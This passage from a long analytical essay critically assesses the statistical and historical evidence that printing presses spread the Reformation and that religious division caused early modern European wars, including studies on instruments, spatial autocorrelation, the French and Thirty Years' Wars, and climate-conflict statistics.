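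The 24 included Rome and Vienna, the seat of the Catholic Habsburgs. On a common scale, nearness to Rome had the second-strongest effect of all 26 places, more than three times as strong as nearness to Wittenberg, which came 23rd. It is implausible that being closer to Rome made people Protestant. Part of this odd result could come from Cantoni's regression, which also included latitude and longitude. These already determine a city's distance from everywhere, so an extra distance variable is hard to interpret. But Zhao got similar results after dropping longitude.

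The likely explanation is spatial autocorrelation, the tendency of neighbouring places to resemble each other. Suppose eight towns lie along a road with a famous bakery at its western end. The prince who rules the four western towns turns Protestant, and the prince who rules the four eastern ones stays Catholic, so the Protestant towns are the four nearest the bakery. If the towns had decided independently and four had converted, the chance of this pattern would have been 1 in 70. A standard test would therefore give strong evidence that the bakery spread Protestantism. But the test wrongly treats the towns as eight independent decisions. Only the two princes decided, and the chance that the western prince would be the one to convert was 1 in 2.

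Zhao also simulated the problem on an imaginary square map. In each simulation, a town's chance of conversion depended only on its distance from a randomly chosen centre. Zhao then tested whether distance from a second random point, which had no influence, would look like a cause. At the 5% level, a sound test should give a false positive about 5% of the time, but this one did so about 94% of the time. Even with fifty true centres, and each town influenced by the nearest, the false positive rate was 68%.

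The 94% figure somewhat overstates the danger for a real study. Each of Zhao's trials used a thousand imaginary towns with no quirks of their own, so even a very weak pattern would count as significant. Rubin's final regressions used between 200 and 361 real cities, which are much less orderly. However, the placebo test used real German cities and still gave the wrong result almost every time.

Zhao's placebo tests concern Wittenberg, so they don't directly show that distance from Mainz fails. Zhao's case against Mainz is mainly historical. By 1480, printers had set up in more than 120 cities across what are now twelve countries. Zhao sees no reason why, with presses so widespread, distance from Mainz should still have decided who had one in 1500. The argument is good but not conclusive, because a technology can spread quickly and still reach nearby places first. A city that got its printer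 in the 1460s would normally still count as a press city in 1500.

Rubin also took some precautions against the bakery problem. He controlled for region and for distance from both Wittenberg and Zürich, and he grouped cities by ruler when he calculated his margins of error. Grouping the eight towns in the example by prince would have exposed the mistake. This grouping helps less if neighbouring princes copied each other, and there is evidence that they did.

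The instrument also has to predict presses strongly. Economists measure this with the F-statistic, which by the traditional rule should be above 10. Rubin's values were between 11 and 14.5, but Zhao cites more recent work that puts the threshold above 100. By that standard Rubin's instrument is weak, and his margins of error are probably too narrow.

For these reasons it would be unwise to quote 29 points, let alone 52, as the measured effect of a printing press. Rubin's ordinary regressions, which suggest an effect of about 10 points later in the century, escape much of this criticism because they do not use distance from Mainz as an instrument. But they bring back the selection problem that he introduced the instrument to solve. Becker and Rubin themselves concede, in a 2016 survey with the sociologist Steven Pfaff (*Causes and consequences of the Protestant Reformation*), that economists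 could pay more attention to historical evidence when they choose and justify their instruments.

### When printers died

In *New media and competition*, Dittmar and Seabold (2019) used printers' deaths as an instrument instead of geography. The great advantage is that these deaths have little to do with where a city is. Dittmar and Seabold also asked whether the number of printers in a city mattered, rather than comparing cities with and without a press.

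Dittmar and Seabold studied more than 190 German-speaking cities and towns, according to Naked Capitalism's *Media, Markets and Institutional Change* (2015), which reposts an early summary of the project. Only 55 had printing before 1517, and the typical printing city had two firms. To measure religious content, they trained software to recognise the vocabulary of known Protestant and Catholic writers, then used it to classify every religious publication. Titles at the time often described a book's contents at length, which gave the software plenty of text to analyse.

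Cities with one more printing firm just before the Reformation tended to print about 20% more Protestant content afterwards. The clearest difference was between cities with two or three firms and cities with one or none. This is probably because a printer with a local monopoly could make a good living from safe work, while printers with rivals had to find something new to sell. Firms also competed on price. Dittmar and Seabold report in their article for the LSE that book prices in a city fell by 25% when another firm entered.

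A third printer may have moved to a city because its people were already keen on new ideas, but printers' deaths offer a way around this selection problem. Printers in the same city often agreed not to compete, and these agreements tended to collapse when one of them died. In *New media, competition and growth* (2015), Dittmar found that the dead printer's firm then produced much less, but new firms moved in and the city's total output rose. Dittmar and Seabold found that cities that lost a printer shortly before 1517 went on to print more Protestant books and were more likely to pass laws setting up the new church. Because the exact year of a printer's death was mostly chance, these differences are hard to attribute to the character of the citizens.

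Cities with more printers will also have more printer deaths, so the deaths may partly reflect the size of a city's printing industry. Dittmar and Seabold partly address this by also looking at the deaths of printers who had already retired, which would also be more common in big printing centres but should not have opened the market to anyone. Still, only 55 cities had printers before Luther, and few of those can have lost one at the right time. Their results for laws also measure something narrower than conversion, since fewer than 55% of the cities that became Protestant ever passed such laws, according to research cited in Becker and colleagues' survey.

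Even with these limits, this is better evidence than distance from Mainz that printing affected the Reformation, because the exclusion restriction is easier to believe. But the results are hard to explain by the technology alone. Presses worked the same way in cities with one printer as in cities with three, yet they spread Luther's ideas less where there was only one. Dittmar and Seabold conclude that people often credit printing technology with changes that depended on competition between printers. The difference between cities with one printer and cities with more was greatest under a prince's rule. Becker and colleagues suggest that ideas moved freely enough in the free cities even with only one printer.

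### Clocks, students and neighbouring princes

In *A Time to Print, a Time to Reform*, Boerner, Rubin and Severgnini (2021) looked further back, to the public mechanical clocks that towns began installing at the end of the thirteenth century. Clockmakers were often locksmiths or goldsmiths, and a town that could keep a clock running had people who could repair a press. Towns with a clock by 1450 were 34 to 40 percentage points more likely to have a press by 1500. This supports the suspicion that cities with presses were already unusual before the presses arrived, though in their technical skills as well as their clergy.

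The study used a town's past experience of solar eclipses as the instrumental variable for clocks, with a separate one for presses. Eclipses encouraged people to build astronomical instruments, the forerunners of the mechanical clock. Clocks had no consistent effect of their own on the Reformation. This somewhat supports the case for print, because if skilled craftsmen had simply been more open to Luther, clock towns should have converted whether or not they had a press. Towns with a press were 33 percentage points more likely to convert by 1530, and 36 points more likely by 1600.

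This study uses Rubin's data on presses and religion and, like his, relies on distance from Mainz, so it doesn't independently confirm his result. In Rubin's working paper, the effect of a press fell by almost half between 1530 and 1600, and he offered an explanation for the fall. In this study, the effect grew slightly. If adding clocks to the model is enough to remove the decline, his explanation may be unnecessary.

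Hyojoung Kim and Steven Pfaff looked for the cause in students rather than presses. Their 2012 study, which Becker and colleagues summarise, counted the students whom 457 towns in the Empire sent to different universities. Those at Wittenberg or Basel between 1517 and 1522 were learning at the centres of the new movement, and many of them brought it home. Having about 2.7 times as many of these students (one unit on the study's logarithmic scale) almost tripled a town's odds of adopting the Reformation, which would raise a 25% chance to nearly 50%. Similar ties to Cologne and Louvain, where the professors were firmly Catholic, cut the odds by 41%, which would lower the same 25% chance to about 16%.

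Selection is a problem here too. By 1520 Luther was famous, and parents who admired him were more likely to send a son to Wittenberg. But the result fits Scribner's evidence that most Protestant preachers had been to university. Rubin has also become interested in personal ties, and in 2020 he published a study with Becker, Pfaff and Yuan Hsiao on the role of Luther's own network in spreading the Reformation.

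Cantoni's explanation puts the decision with the princes. A ruler who broke with Rome risked an attack by the emperor, and the risk was smaller if the rulers next door had already done the same, because they could serve as allies. Their reforms also gave him something to copy. By Becker and colleagues' account, when the share of neighbouring princes who had adopted the Reformation was one standard deviation higher, a prince was 17 points likelier to adopt it in the following period. (A standard deviation is a measure of the typical spread between cases.)

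Cantoni thought that princes copied their neighbours and that the copying began in Luther's own Electoral Saxony, which would explain why distance from Wittenberg seemed to matter. Zhao doubts that it began there, because Electoral Saxony was intertwined with the lands of the other branch of the Saxon dynasty, which was strongly Catholic in the 1520s, and because Prussia and Hesse turned Protestant at about the same time. But princes could have copied their neighbours even if the copying began in several places at once. Such copying would also make distance from Rome look like a cause of Protestantism.

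These explanations are compatible. A student might bring pamphlets home from Wittenberg, and a prince might find it easier to break with Rome once the townspeople had read them. But Rubin doesn't control for students or for the choices of neighbouring princes. If towns with presses also sent more students to Wittenberg, some of the effect he attributes to the press is due to the students.

### What a comparison of cities leaves out

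Even a perfect instrument would only measure the advantage of having a press in town, and people in other towns could read pamphlets too. Printers usually reprinted works instead of shipping them, because paper was heavy and easily damaged. But Dittmar cites contracts from the late 1500s in which a journey of about 360 kilometres added 20% to the price of a book. That would hardly have stopped a determined buyer, and a preacher needed only one copy to pass its ideas on to a congregation.

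A figure of 10 or 29 points is very weak evidence of how far the Reformation would have spread if Gutenberg had never built his press. The estimates could be too low. If pamphlets had reached every German city equally easily, cities with and without a press would have converted at the same rate, and an economist comparing them would find no effect, even if none of them would have converted without print. The estimates could also be too high. If reformers moved to printing cities from nearby towns, the gap between the two would widen without making Germany any more Protestant. Mackie's influenza example applies here. All these studies compare cities exposed to print, as one might compare people exposed to the virus to learn why some fell ill, and none compares them with a Europe without print.

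The results also apply only to regions where cities could either become Protestant or stay Catholic. Venice and Rome were among the ten largest printing centres in Europe before 1500, but no city in Italy became Protestant, so both drop out of Rubin's final regressions. Becker and colleagues similarly point out that the research as a whole covers just one case, the Empire, however many cities it contains.

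Finally, the outcome in these studies is a city's religion, its church laws or the contents of its books. Boerner and colleagues mention in their historical background that the Reformation "triggered over a century of violent religious wars", but the outcome they test is which towns became Protestant. Data like these don't distinguish a city whose council changed its church by a peaceful vote from one that later went to war over it.

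## Whether religious division led to war

Contrasts between countries raise doubts about the popular story's third claim, that the division of the church led to wars. Sweden and Denmark became Lutheran in the sixteenth century without decades of fighting between Catholic and Protestant subjects, while France stayed Catholic and had eight civil wars in 36 years. The Newberry Library gives the conventional view, that the causes of the wars "were rooted in religious differences". French writers were already arguing about whether religion was the cause during the wars themselves.

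### Could people then fight "over religion"?

The theologian William Cavanaugh thinks the category of religious violence is misleading. In *The Myth of Religious Violence* (2009), he argued that people in sixteenth-century France did not yet have the modern idea of religion as an organised set of beliefs and practices, separate from secular life. For much of the Middle Ages, the Latin word *religio* mostly meant the life of monks and clergy. If nobody separated religion from politics, it makes little sense to ask which of them caused a war. He also pointed to many cases in which Catholics fought other Catholics or allied with Protestants.

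The historian Philip Benedict (2016), in *Were the French Wars of Religion Really Wars of Religion?*, replies that French people at the time did tell the two apart. By 1560 their documents often mentioned the "two religions" in the kingdom. A Protestant treatise of 1573 distinguished wars for territory, honour or revenge from wars for religion. In 1593 a Catholic nobleman explained why he had stopped fighting Henry IV once the king became a Catholic. He wrote that further fighting could "no longer be called a war of religion" and would have been a war of state, ambition and usurpation. He evidently thought that a war of religion could turn into a war of state.

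Benedict seems to be right about the vocabulary, but that doesn't settle what caused the wars. The Catholic historian François de Belleforest wrote in 1579 that the great nobles' ambitions and rivalries were also to blame. But a devout Catholic would have called the Protestant leaders ambitious whether or not they were. Most educated people believed that God had written some knowledge of true religion in every conscience, and concluded that anyone who held false beliefs must have given in to greed, lust or ambition. Partisans on both sides therefore accused their enemies of acting "under the cloak of religion".

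### The German Peasants' War

The Peasants' War is probably the best case for print as a direct cause of revolt. It began in the Black Forest in 1524 with disputes between peasants and their lords over dues and labour. In March 1525, rebels meeting in the town of Memmingen adopted a list of demands called the Twelve Articles. The first claimed the right of each community to choose its own pastor, and the third rejected serfdom because Christ had redeemed everyone. Most of the others dealt with tithes, rents, labour services, and rights to woods and game. Printers issued some 25 editions within about two months, and through these, rebel bands far from Memmingen adopted the Articles as a common programme for what had been local disputes.

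The quarrels were older than the Reformation. Peasants in south-western Germany had plotted revolts since the 1490s under the sign of the *Bundschuh*, the laced boot they wore, and in 1514 a new tax set off a rising in Württemberg. Those revolts stayed small or regional. Luther's language of Christian freedom, preachers who applied it to serfdom, and the printed articles are plausible reasons why the revolt of 1525 spread so much further. The lords were also short of soldiers, because many German mercenaries were in Italy, fighting for the emperor against France. After the emperor's victory at Pavia in February 1525, these men could return, and the princes' armies crushed the rebels within months.

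The two sides in the Peasants' War did not divide by church. At the battle of Frankenhausen in May 1525, Philip of Hesse, who had recently taken up Luther's cause, fought the peasants alongside the Catholic Duke Georg of Saxony. The revolt broke out over rents and lordship, and print and preaching mainly affected its size. If that is right, the war is evidence that print could spread an uprising, but only weak evidence about whether the split between churches caused wars.

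### The French wars

From 1555, growing numbers of French Protestants left the Catholic Church for illegal congregations, which took much of their direction from Calvinist Geneva. Henry II persecuted them but kept control of the country. In 1559 he died after a jousting accident, leaving a heavily indebted crown to his fifteen-year-old son, Francis II. Early the next year, armed conspirators at Amboise tried to separate Francis from his chief advisers, the Catholic Guise family. Francis soon died too, and his mother, Catherine de' Medici, governed for his younger brother. In January 1562 the crown granted the Protestants freedom of worship. Leading Catholic nobles objected, and that March the Duke of Guise's men massacred Protestants at Vassy. The Protestants took up arms under the Prince of Condé, and the first war began.

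Benedict finds religious and political aims mixed in almost every manifesto. Condé's followers swore to defend the honour of God, free the king from his advisers and uphold his laws. The Amboise conspirators said that some of them wanted to follow the reformed gospel, but that "this cause alone would never have led them to take arms". The Catholic League of 1585 wanted to keep a heretic off the throne, but also protested against new taxes and the power of royal favourites.

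Court politics cannot explain why ordinary people killed their neighbours. The historian Natalie Zemon Davis argued in *The Rites of Violence* (1973) that rioters were trying to cleanse their towns. In passages quoted in First Things' *Pollution and Purgation in the Reformation*, she wrote that Catholics and Protestants both feared that pollution in a community "would surely provoke the wrath of God". The violence was often connected with worship in its time, place and form, and it drew on familiar rituals of punishment and purification. Catholic crowds abused Protestant Bibles and the bodies of the Protestant dead, which makes sense as an attempt to remove contamination but hardly as a way to win power at court.

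Mack Holt, a historian of the French wars, built on Davis's work. As First Things' *Wars of Decontamination* reports, he denies that three generations of French people were willing to die over how to get to heaven or what happens during the mass. He argues that religion meant "a body of believers" to them more than a body of beliefs. In *Conclusions* (2012), the last chapter of his history, Holt calls this religion "more social than intellectual" and gives it a central role in the wars. His *Why do people kill for their religion?* (2026) uses this view to explain why Catherine's attempts at coexistence failed. Catholics thought that heretics living among them endangered their community and their own salvation, and Protestants would not accept peace edicts that let them worship only in certain places.

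Holt's account supports the claim that religion mattered, but it fits poorly with the claim that cheap print led people to fight by spreading ideas. A Catholic didn't have to read anything to be angry that his neighbour refused to kneel as a procession passed. Print did help the Protestant congregations grow, since Geneva supplied them with books, and both sides used print to recruit once the fighting began. Condé, for instance, published declarations of his aims.

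The outbreak of war in 1562 seems to have depended on both religious division and a weak crown. Under Henry II, France was divided by religion but had no civil war. Without Protestants, a boy king and quarrelling nobles could still have led to a fight at court, but the nobles would not have had thousands of believers across the country ready to join them. Succession mattered again in 1584, when the king's last brother died and the Protestant Henry of Navarre became heir to the throne. Until then, according to Benedict, the wars had mostly been about how much freedom of worship to allow. Afterwards they were about who could be king, but this was a religious question too, because Catholics objected to Henry of Navarre for being Protestant.

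### The Thirty Years' War

In Germany, the Peace of Augsburg of 1555 recognised Lutherans as well as Catholics and let the princes choose between the two churches. The Empire then had 63 years of relative peace, a record Germany did not equal until 2008. There were exceptions, as when Bavarian and Spanish troops drove out the archbishop of Cologne, who had turned Protestant in 1582 and tried to keep his principality. But nothing in Germany resembled the St Bartholomew's massacre of 1572, in which French Catholics killed at least 10,000 Protestants. In *The 30 Years’ War (1618-48) and the Second Defenestration of Prague*, the historian Peter Wilson (2018) gives this long peace as a reason to doubt that war was inevitable in 1618. He also denies that the war that followed was primarily religious.

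Wilson's explanation starts with the weakness of the Austrian Habsburgs, the emperor's family. They needed money to defend Hungary against the Ottomans, and the nobles in their provincial assemblies, many of them Protestant by the 1570s, demanded religious and political concessions in return for taxes. Rival archdukes conceded still more between 1608 and 1611, while competing for the nobles' support in a dispute over the succession. Then Archduke Ferdinand, who was the heir by 1617, began to reserve new posts at court and in the army for Catholics. In May 1618 a group of Protestant nobles in Bohemia threw two Habsburg councillors and their secretary out of a window in Prague Castle. (All three survived.) The rebels knew they were a minority and hoped to force the moderate majority to take sides.

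The revolt could have stayed local. It spread partly because Frederick V, the Calvinist ruler of the Palatinate, accepted the Bohemian crown from the rebels, and partly because the Habsburgs, after they won, confiscated the rebels' land and gave or sold it cheaply to loyal nobles. This created a large group of exiles who had little left to lose and whom foreign powers could recruit. Spain helped Austria because it wanted Austrian help against the Dutch. The Dutch and the French paid the emperor's enemies to keep the Habsburgs busy, while Denmark and Sweden hoped to gain territory.

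The alliances did not follow religious lines. Most Lutheran princes tried to stay neutral or backed the Catholic emperor, and Catholic France paid for Lutheran armies. The Bohemian rebels asked the Muslim sultan for troops rather than arm their own peasants. In *The Thirty Years War*, Wilson (2010) wrote that most parties appealed for help by citing their constitutional rights. He also blamed atrocities such as the sack of Magdeburg in 1631 on poor military organisation rather than sectarian hatred. If he is right, the popular story's fourth claim is also doubtful, because religion would explain little of the death toll, which Wilson puts at five million or more, about a fifth of the Empire's population.

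Other historians give religion a bigger part. Wilson's review of recent books, *The Thirty Years War 1618-48*, names Axel Gotthard as the leading defender of the religious explanation. Gotthard argues that by 1608 the Empire had split into two camps that could no longer communicate, because each feared that compromise would endanger souls. A Protestant Union did form in 1608 and a Catholic League in 1609, but the Union never recruited most of the Lutheran states, and it collapsed in 1621 without having formally fought the League. The leaders of the two alliances, Frederick V and Maximilian of Bavaria, were still meeting in February 1618, which one historian considers a serious attempt to reduce tension. Herfried Münkler takes a middle position, calling religion an "accelerator" of political conflicts. At the opposite extreme from Gotthard, Negredo del Cerro's *¿Una guerra de religión o una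 religión para la guerra?* (2019) treats religion as ideological cover for a war with other causes. Wilson thinks most leaders did have religious goals, but saw them as distant and pursued them pragmatically.

Wilson makes a convincing case that this was not a war between a Catholic bloc and a Protestant one, but it still might not have happened without the Reformation. Ferdinand judged loyalty by religion. The princes were also arguing over church lands, about a seventh of the Empire, because the treaty of 1555 had reserved them for Catholics. Without the Reformation, Bohemian nobles might still have quarrelled with the Habsburgs over taxes and offices, but it is hard to see how this crisis would have arisen in 1618. In Mackie's terms, religious division looks like one necessary part of a set of causes that also included a disputed succession and a dynasty short of money. Chance also mattered.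 Johannes Burkhardt, another historian in Wilson's review, stresses that Emperor Matthias died in March 1619, during talks to end the revolt.

There is little sign that print was an immediate cause of the war. Weekly newspapers spread word of the revolt, but the rebels were reacting to Ferdinand's appointments, which they would have known about without newspapers. The great comet of 1618 appeared in November, six months after the revolt began, so the alarm it caused could not have started the revolt, although many histories of the war open with it. Printed polemics may have made the war look more religious than it was. Wilson notes that it was largely polemics and commentators far from the fighting that presented the war as a struggle between Protestants and Catholics. English readers, for instance, followed the Lutheran king of Sweden's victories in a serial called *The Swedish Intelligencer*.

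### England's pamphlets came after the collapse

England seems at first to fit the popular story better. Charles I's censorship broke down in 1641, pamphlet publishing surged, and civil war began in August 1642. George Thomason, a London bookseller who tried to collect everything, acquired around twenty items from 1640, about 700 from 1641 and nearly 2,000 from 1642. He had barely started collecting in 1640, so the increase in his collection from 1640 to 1641 overstates the increase in publishing.

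The government had already broken down before the boom. Charles tried to impose a new prayer book on Scotland in 1637, the Scots rebelled, and he lost two short wars against them in 1639 and 1640. He then needed money, which only Parliament could grant. In July 1641 Parliament abolished Star Chamber, the royal court that had enforced the censorship. The presses of 1641 were the same as those of 1639, and printers used them more freely because the king could no longer stop them. (The sociologist Jack Goldstone and the historian Geoffrey Parker look for the causes of the crisis in population, revenue and climate.)

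The pamphlet boom came too late to have caused the collapse, but it could still have helped cause the war that followed. In October 1641 Catholics in Ireland rebelled, and London printers sold exaggerated accounts of massacres while Parliament and the king were arguing over who should command an army. These pamphlets probably helped persuade people that compromise was dangerous. Some illegal print had also circulated before the collapse, including appeals that the Scottish rebels smuggled into England. Print may therefore have contributed to both the collapse and the war, but the boom itself was largely a result of political breakdown.

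### Ottoman armies and solar eclipses

We can't learn from case histories how often religious division led to war in general. The economist Murat Iyigun studied what held Europeans back from fighting each other, testing whether they had fewer conflicts among themselves in years when the Ottomans were fighting in Europe (*Ottoman Conquests and European Ecclesiastical Pluralism*, 2006). He used a catalogue of conflicts that killed at least 32 people, in which Europeans averaged 1.43 conflicts a year among themselves between 1450 and 1600. Allowing for population, the trend over time and the number of conflicts in the previous year, he found that each additional Ottoman engagement went with about 0.5 fewer conflicts among Europeans, a fall of roughly a third.

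The published version, *Luther and Suleyman* (Iyigun 2008), gives a somewhat smaller effect. It estimates that, around 1500, Ottoman conquests reduced new conflicts among Europeans by roughly 25% and long-running ones by more than 15%. Iyigun also found that, from the 1520s to the 1650s, Protestants and Catholics fought each other less often when the Ottomans were active in Europe. He argues in his book *War, Peace, and Prosperity in the Name of God* that this was because Catholic rulers needed their resources for defence against the Ottomans and had too little left to suppress the Protestants.

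Emperor Charles V fits this pattern, since he attacked the Protestant princes in 1546, soon after agreeing to a truce with the sultan. His later defeat fits Wilson's kind of explanation better. According to Becker and colleagues, some of his former allies were among the German princes who rebelled against his growing power and had him fleeing to Italy by 1552.

The causation might run the other way, with the Ottomans choosing when to attack according to what Europeans were doing. Iyigun answers that a sensible sultan would have attacked while Europeans were fighting each other, which would have hidden the effect Iyigun found rather than created it. His results also held when he used the previous year's Ottoman campaigns. But the data cover only 150 years on one continent, and other things changed during that time. He expected Ottoman campaigns to matter more for conflicts closer to Istanbul,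 and the evidence for this was mixed. The exact percentages are therefore doubtful. The basic finding is more believable, and it suggests that religious enemies could put off a war when they had a more urgent one to fight.

Barber, Jetter and Krieger (2023), in *Foreshadowing Mars*, tried to measure the effect of religious feeling itself. They estimated how religious a society was in a given year from the share of religious words in its books and, separately, from the share of babies with distinctly Christian names, then checked whether the state started a war the next year. Their main analysis has 21,313 observations from 1500 to 1714, each covering one state, one possible opponent and one year. On average, a state attacked a given opponent about once in 125 years, or 0.008 times a year. When religious language was one standard deviation more common, the rate was higher by only 0.0016 attacks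 a year.

War can also make people more religious, so the economists used solar eclipses as an instrument. Most Europeans saw eclipses as supernatural events, and rulers could not control when they happened. Religious language became more common in years when an eclipse covered at least 75% of the sun over a state's capital. With this instrument, a one-standard-deviation rise in religious language added 0.0817 attacks a year against each opponent, about 51 times the estimate without it. Such a rise would take a state from attacking each opponent once in 125 years to once in about 11.

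Some of the economists' checks are impressive. Attacks rose in the year after an eclipse but not in the years before it, and eclipses that happened while the sun was below the horizon had no effect. Even so, an effect of this size is hard to believe. The same Spanish eclipse is counted once for every opponent of Spain that year, so the 21,313 observations contain far fewer independent events. The language data cover five states for about 200 years each, and a capital saw a suitable eclipse only about once in 15 years, which leaves roughly 65 cases. The economists' margins of error, which group observations by pair of states, do not solve this problem. An eclipse might also have encouraged a king to attack because his astrologer called it a good omen, without making his subjects any more religious.

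The effect, whatever its true size, is little evidence about whether the Reformation led to war. The study covers wars between states, so it leaves out the French civil wars and the Peasants' War. Its main analysis also doesn't compare wars between Catholics and Protestants with wars between states of the same church. The estimated effect was about 2.4 times as large for attacks on Muslim states as for attacks in general, but Christians had fought Muslims for centuries before Gutenberg. Religious feeling could have made war more likely even if neither the split in the church nor the press contributed.

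### From presses to battles

A forecaster might try to estimate the press's effect on war by multiplying the effects at each step. Suppose a press raised a city's chance of becoming Protestant by 29 percentage points, Rubin's estimate using distance from Mainz as an instrument. Suppose also that becoming Protestant raised a city's chance of fighting in a religious war by 20 points, an invented figure because nobody has measured this effect. The press would then raise the chance of fighting by 0.29 × 0.20 = 0.058, or about 6 points. Out of 100 cities that gained a press, about six would fight that otherwise would not have. With the 11 points from Rubin's ordinary regression, the answer would be about two cities.

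Even with perfect numbers, this calculation would mislead, because it treats war as something that happens to one city at a time, while religious wars needed two sides. A region with three Protestant and seven Catholic cities has 21 pairs in which one city is Protestant and the other Catholic. If the press converts three more cities, which is about what 29 points would mean here, the number of mixed pairs rises to 24. In a region that starts with six Protestant cities out of ten, three more conversions reduce the number from 24 to 9. The same effect on conversion could therefore make a religious war more likely in one region and less likely in another.

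Cities also got drawn into wars because of what their neighbours did. A Catholic city with no press might face a siege because the prince next door had turned Protestant. A city-by-city comparison would count this as evidence against a link between printing and war, even if printing had helped to convert the prince. A better study would compare whole regions with different mixtures of churches. It would also have to account for their rulers, since the Empire was thoroughly mixed religiously in 1555 and stayed mostly at peace for two generations.

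## Temperature records and statistics on war

The weather in the Empire may have changed between the peace of 1555 and the outbreak of war in 1618. Several teams have tried to measure how closely war in Europe followed temperature, and their statistics need as much checking as those on printing presses.

### How to take the temperature of 1600

The longest continuous thermometer record, for central England, starts in 1659. For earlier years, researchers use proxies, which are natural or written traces that varied with temperature. In cold places, for example, trees add a narrower ring of wood in a cool summer. To turn rings into degrees, researchers compare them with thermometer readings for the years that have both, then apply the same relationship to older wood. If rings in modern wood were 0.2 millimetres narrower for each degree of cooling, a ring from 1601 that was 0.1 millimetres narrower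 than usual would suggest a summer half a degree cooler.

Other proxies include ice cores, corals, stalagmites, lake mud and written records of frozen rivers or ripening grapes. One widely used reconstruction combines 1,036 tree-ring series with about a hundred series of other kinds. *Winter is Coming* (Iyigun, Nunn and Qian, 2017), an economic study of cooling and war, reports that this reconstruction gives accurate averages for decades but not for single years. Very slow changes are also hard to recover from tree rings. Rings get narrower as a tree ages, so a researcher who corrects for age may also remove part of a long cooling trend.

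### From cold summers to war

*The causality analysis of climate change and large-scale human crisis* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2011), by a team led by geographers in Hong Kong, makes the most ambitious statistical case for climate. The team assembled sixteen series for 1500 to 1800, including tree rings and body height, and arranged them in a causal chain. In their account, each degree of cooling shortens the growing season by three or four weeks, and some high or northern land goes out of use. Harvests stagnate while the population keeps growing, so grain prices rise and real wages fall. The hardship leads to unrest, some of which turns into war, and to famine and migration, which help disease to spread. War, famine and disease reduce the population until there is enough food again. Food supply responds to temperature at once, while unrest, war and the other consequences follow 5 to 30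 years later.

The team divided the period into a mild phase, a cold phase and a second mild phase. The table gives some of the averages from the study's appendix.

| Average | 1500–1559 (mild) | 1560–1660 (cold) | 1661–1800 (mild) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Hemisphere temperature, relative to 1961–90 | −0.43 °C | −0.53 °C | −0.45 °C |
| Grains harvested per grain sown | 6.2 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| Grain price, grams of silver per litre | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
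| Famine years per decade | 2.8 | 6.3 | 2.9 |
| Wars under way in a year | 7.3 | 10.7 | 4.1 |
| War deaths per year, where the toll is known | 17,000 | 111,000 | 59,000 |
| European population, millions | 85 | 101 | 136 |

Zhang and colleagues put the increase in wars during the cold phase at 41%, although these averages imply 46%. They counted a war in every year that it lasted, so longer wars would raise the figure even if no more wars broke out. Deaths increased far more, with annual war deaths in 1620–50 more than 12 times as high as in 1500–1619.

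The cooling looks small, at 0.10 °C for the hemisphere, but parts of Europe were certainly much colder than that suggests. Around Zurich, temperatures in 1560–99 were 1.3 °C lower than in 1880–1930. The team's European series can't show how large the change was, because it is in standard deviations that can't be converted back into degrees. It also draws on sites as far from the battlefields as western Greenland and the Taimyr peninsula in Siberia.

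The link from cold to expensive grain is probably the best supported in the chain, but the effect is too small to explain the price increase in the table. The economist Waldinger (2015) found that cooling reduced harvests and slowed the growth of cities, though much less in cities with good access to trade. On her estimates, as Iyigun and colleagues report them, one degree of cooling raised wheat prices in ten European cities by about 11%. Grain prices in the table rose by 133%, so even a full degree of cooling would account for only about a twelfth of the increase. Much of the rest probably came from population growth and from American silver, which raised all prices measured in silver. Zhang and colleagues subtracted a straight-line trend from prices before testing them, but that would remove only part of an increase concentrated in one century.

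The last column of the table also fits the theory poorly. After 1660 grain still cost almost twice as much as in the early sixteenth century, and yields had barely recovered. Yet there were fewer wars than in either earlier phase, so something other than food must have changed.

The timing of the deaths is even harder to explain by cold. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that temperatures and grain yields were similar in 1600–1620 and 1620–50, and that the number of wars fell slightly in the second period while deaths rose sharply. They argue that the population had outgrown its food supply, and that once war and famine began to kill farmers and wreck farms, output fell by a further 13% and war, famine and the food shortage all got worse. This is plausible, but it makes war a cause of the food shortage as well as a result. The rise in deaths also comes largely from a single war. Zhang and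 colleagues count about 10 million war deaths in Europe in 1618–49, and Wilson estimates five million or more for the Thirty Years' War alone.

### Thresholds and Granger tests

Some of the statistical links in the chain are partly built into the data. Nobody knows how much food Europe produced in 1600, so the team calculated an index of farm output by dividing the population by the real price of grain. If the population is 100 and the price doubles from 2 to 4, the index falls from 50 to 25, whatever the actual harvest. The calculation itself therefore links low output with high prices.

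The team also tried to date crises from grain prices alone. They took the price in 1560, when the General Crisis is supposed to have begun, and defined a crisis as any period when grain cost more than that. By this definition, the General Crisis lasted from 1559 to 1652 and a medieval crisis lasted from 1264 to 1359. Only the end dates test the method, because the 1559 start follows from the choice of threshold and 1264 is the first year of the price data. The end dates fit reasonably well with what historians say. A similar threshold for temperature did not identify the age of the French Revolution as a crisis. Zhang and colleagues explain the miss by pointing out that Europe's population did not collapse then, but a theory of unrest and war ought to account for those years.

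To show that causes came before effects, they used Granger causality, which is a test of prediction. A researcher who wants to know whether grain prices "Granger-cause" war first predicts each year's wars from the wars of earlier years, then adds earlier grain prices and checks whether the prediction improves:

wars this year = *a* × wars in earlier years + *b* × grain prices in earlier years + error

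Prices pass the test if *b* is reliably different from zero. (In practice, each earlier year has its own *a* and *b*.) Passing doesn't prove causation, since Christmas tree sales would pass as a predictor of Christmas without causing it. All 17 links in the chain passed. Grain prices also passed as a predictor of six outcomes, including unrest, famine and war.

These results depend on annual data that mostly did not exist. The team had famines and plagues by decade, migrations by quarter-century, and population at irregular dates, and filled in the missing years by drawing straight lines between the known points. If one decade had two famine years and the next had six, the filled-in values would climb from 2 to 6 in steps of 0.4, so each value in between would depend partly on famines that had not yet happened. Tests of whether past values predict later ones can't be trusted on data like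 this. One of the study's strongest results is that wars predict population a year later, but a straight line between two distant population estimates can't show what happened in the year after a war.

The published tests also run mostly in one direction. Zhang and colleagues tested whether grain prices predict war but report no test of whether war predicts grain prices, even though armies burned crops and took farmers' horses.

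### What smoothing does to a record

Before calculating correlations, the team smoothed every series with a filter that removes most ups and downs shorter than 40 years. This makes long-term patterns easier to see, and it can also create them. Toss a coin for each of twelve summers, and write +1 for a warm summer and −1 for a cold one. One possible result is:

+1, −1, +1, −1, −1, −1, +1, −1, +1, +1, +1, −1

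Six summers are warm and six are cold, in no particular order. Now replace the summers with five-year averages:

−0.2, −0.6, −0.2, −0.6, −0.2, +0.2, +0.6, +0.2

In a five-year moving average of summer temperatures, each value shares four of its five summers with the next, so the average changes slowly. A chance run of cold summers followed by a few warm ones can therefore look like a cold era giving way to a warm one.

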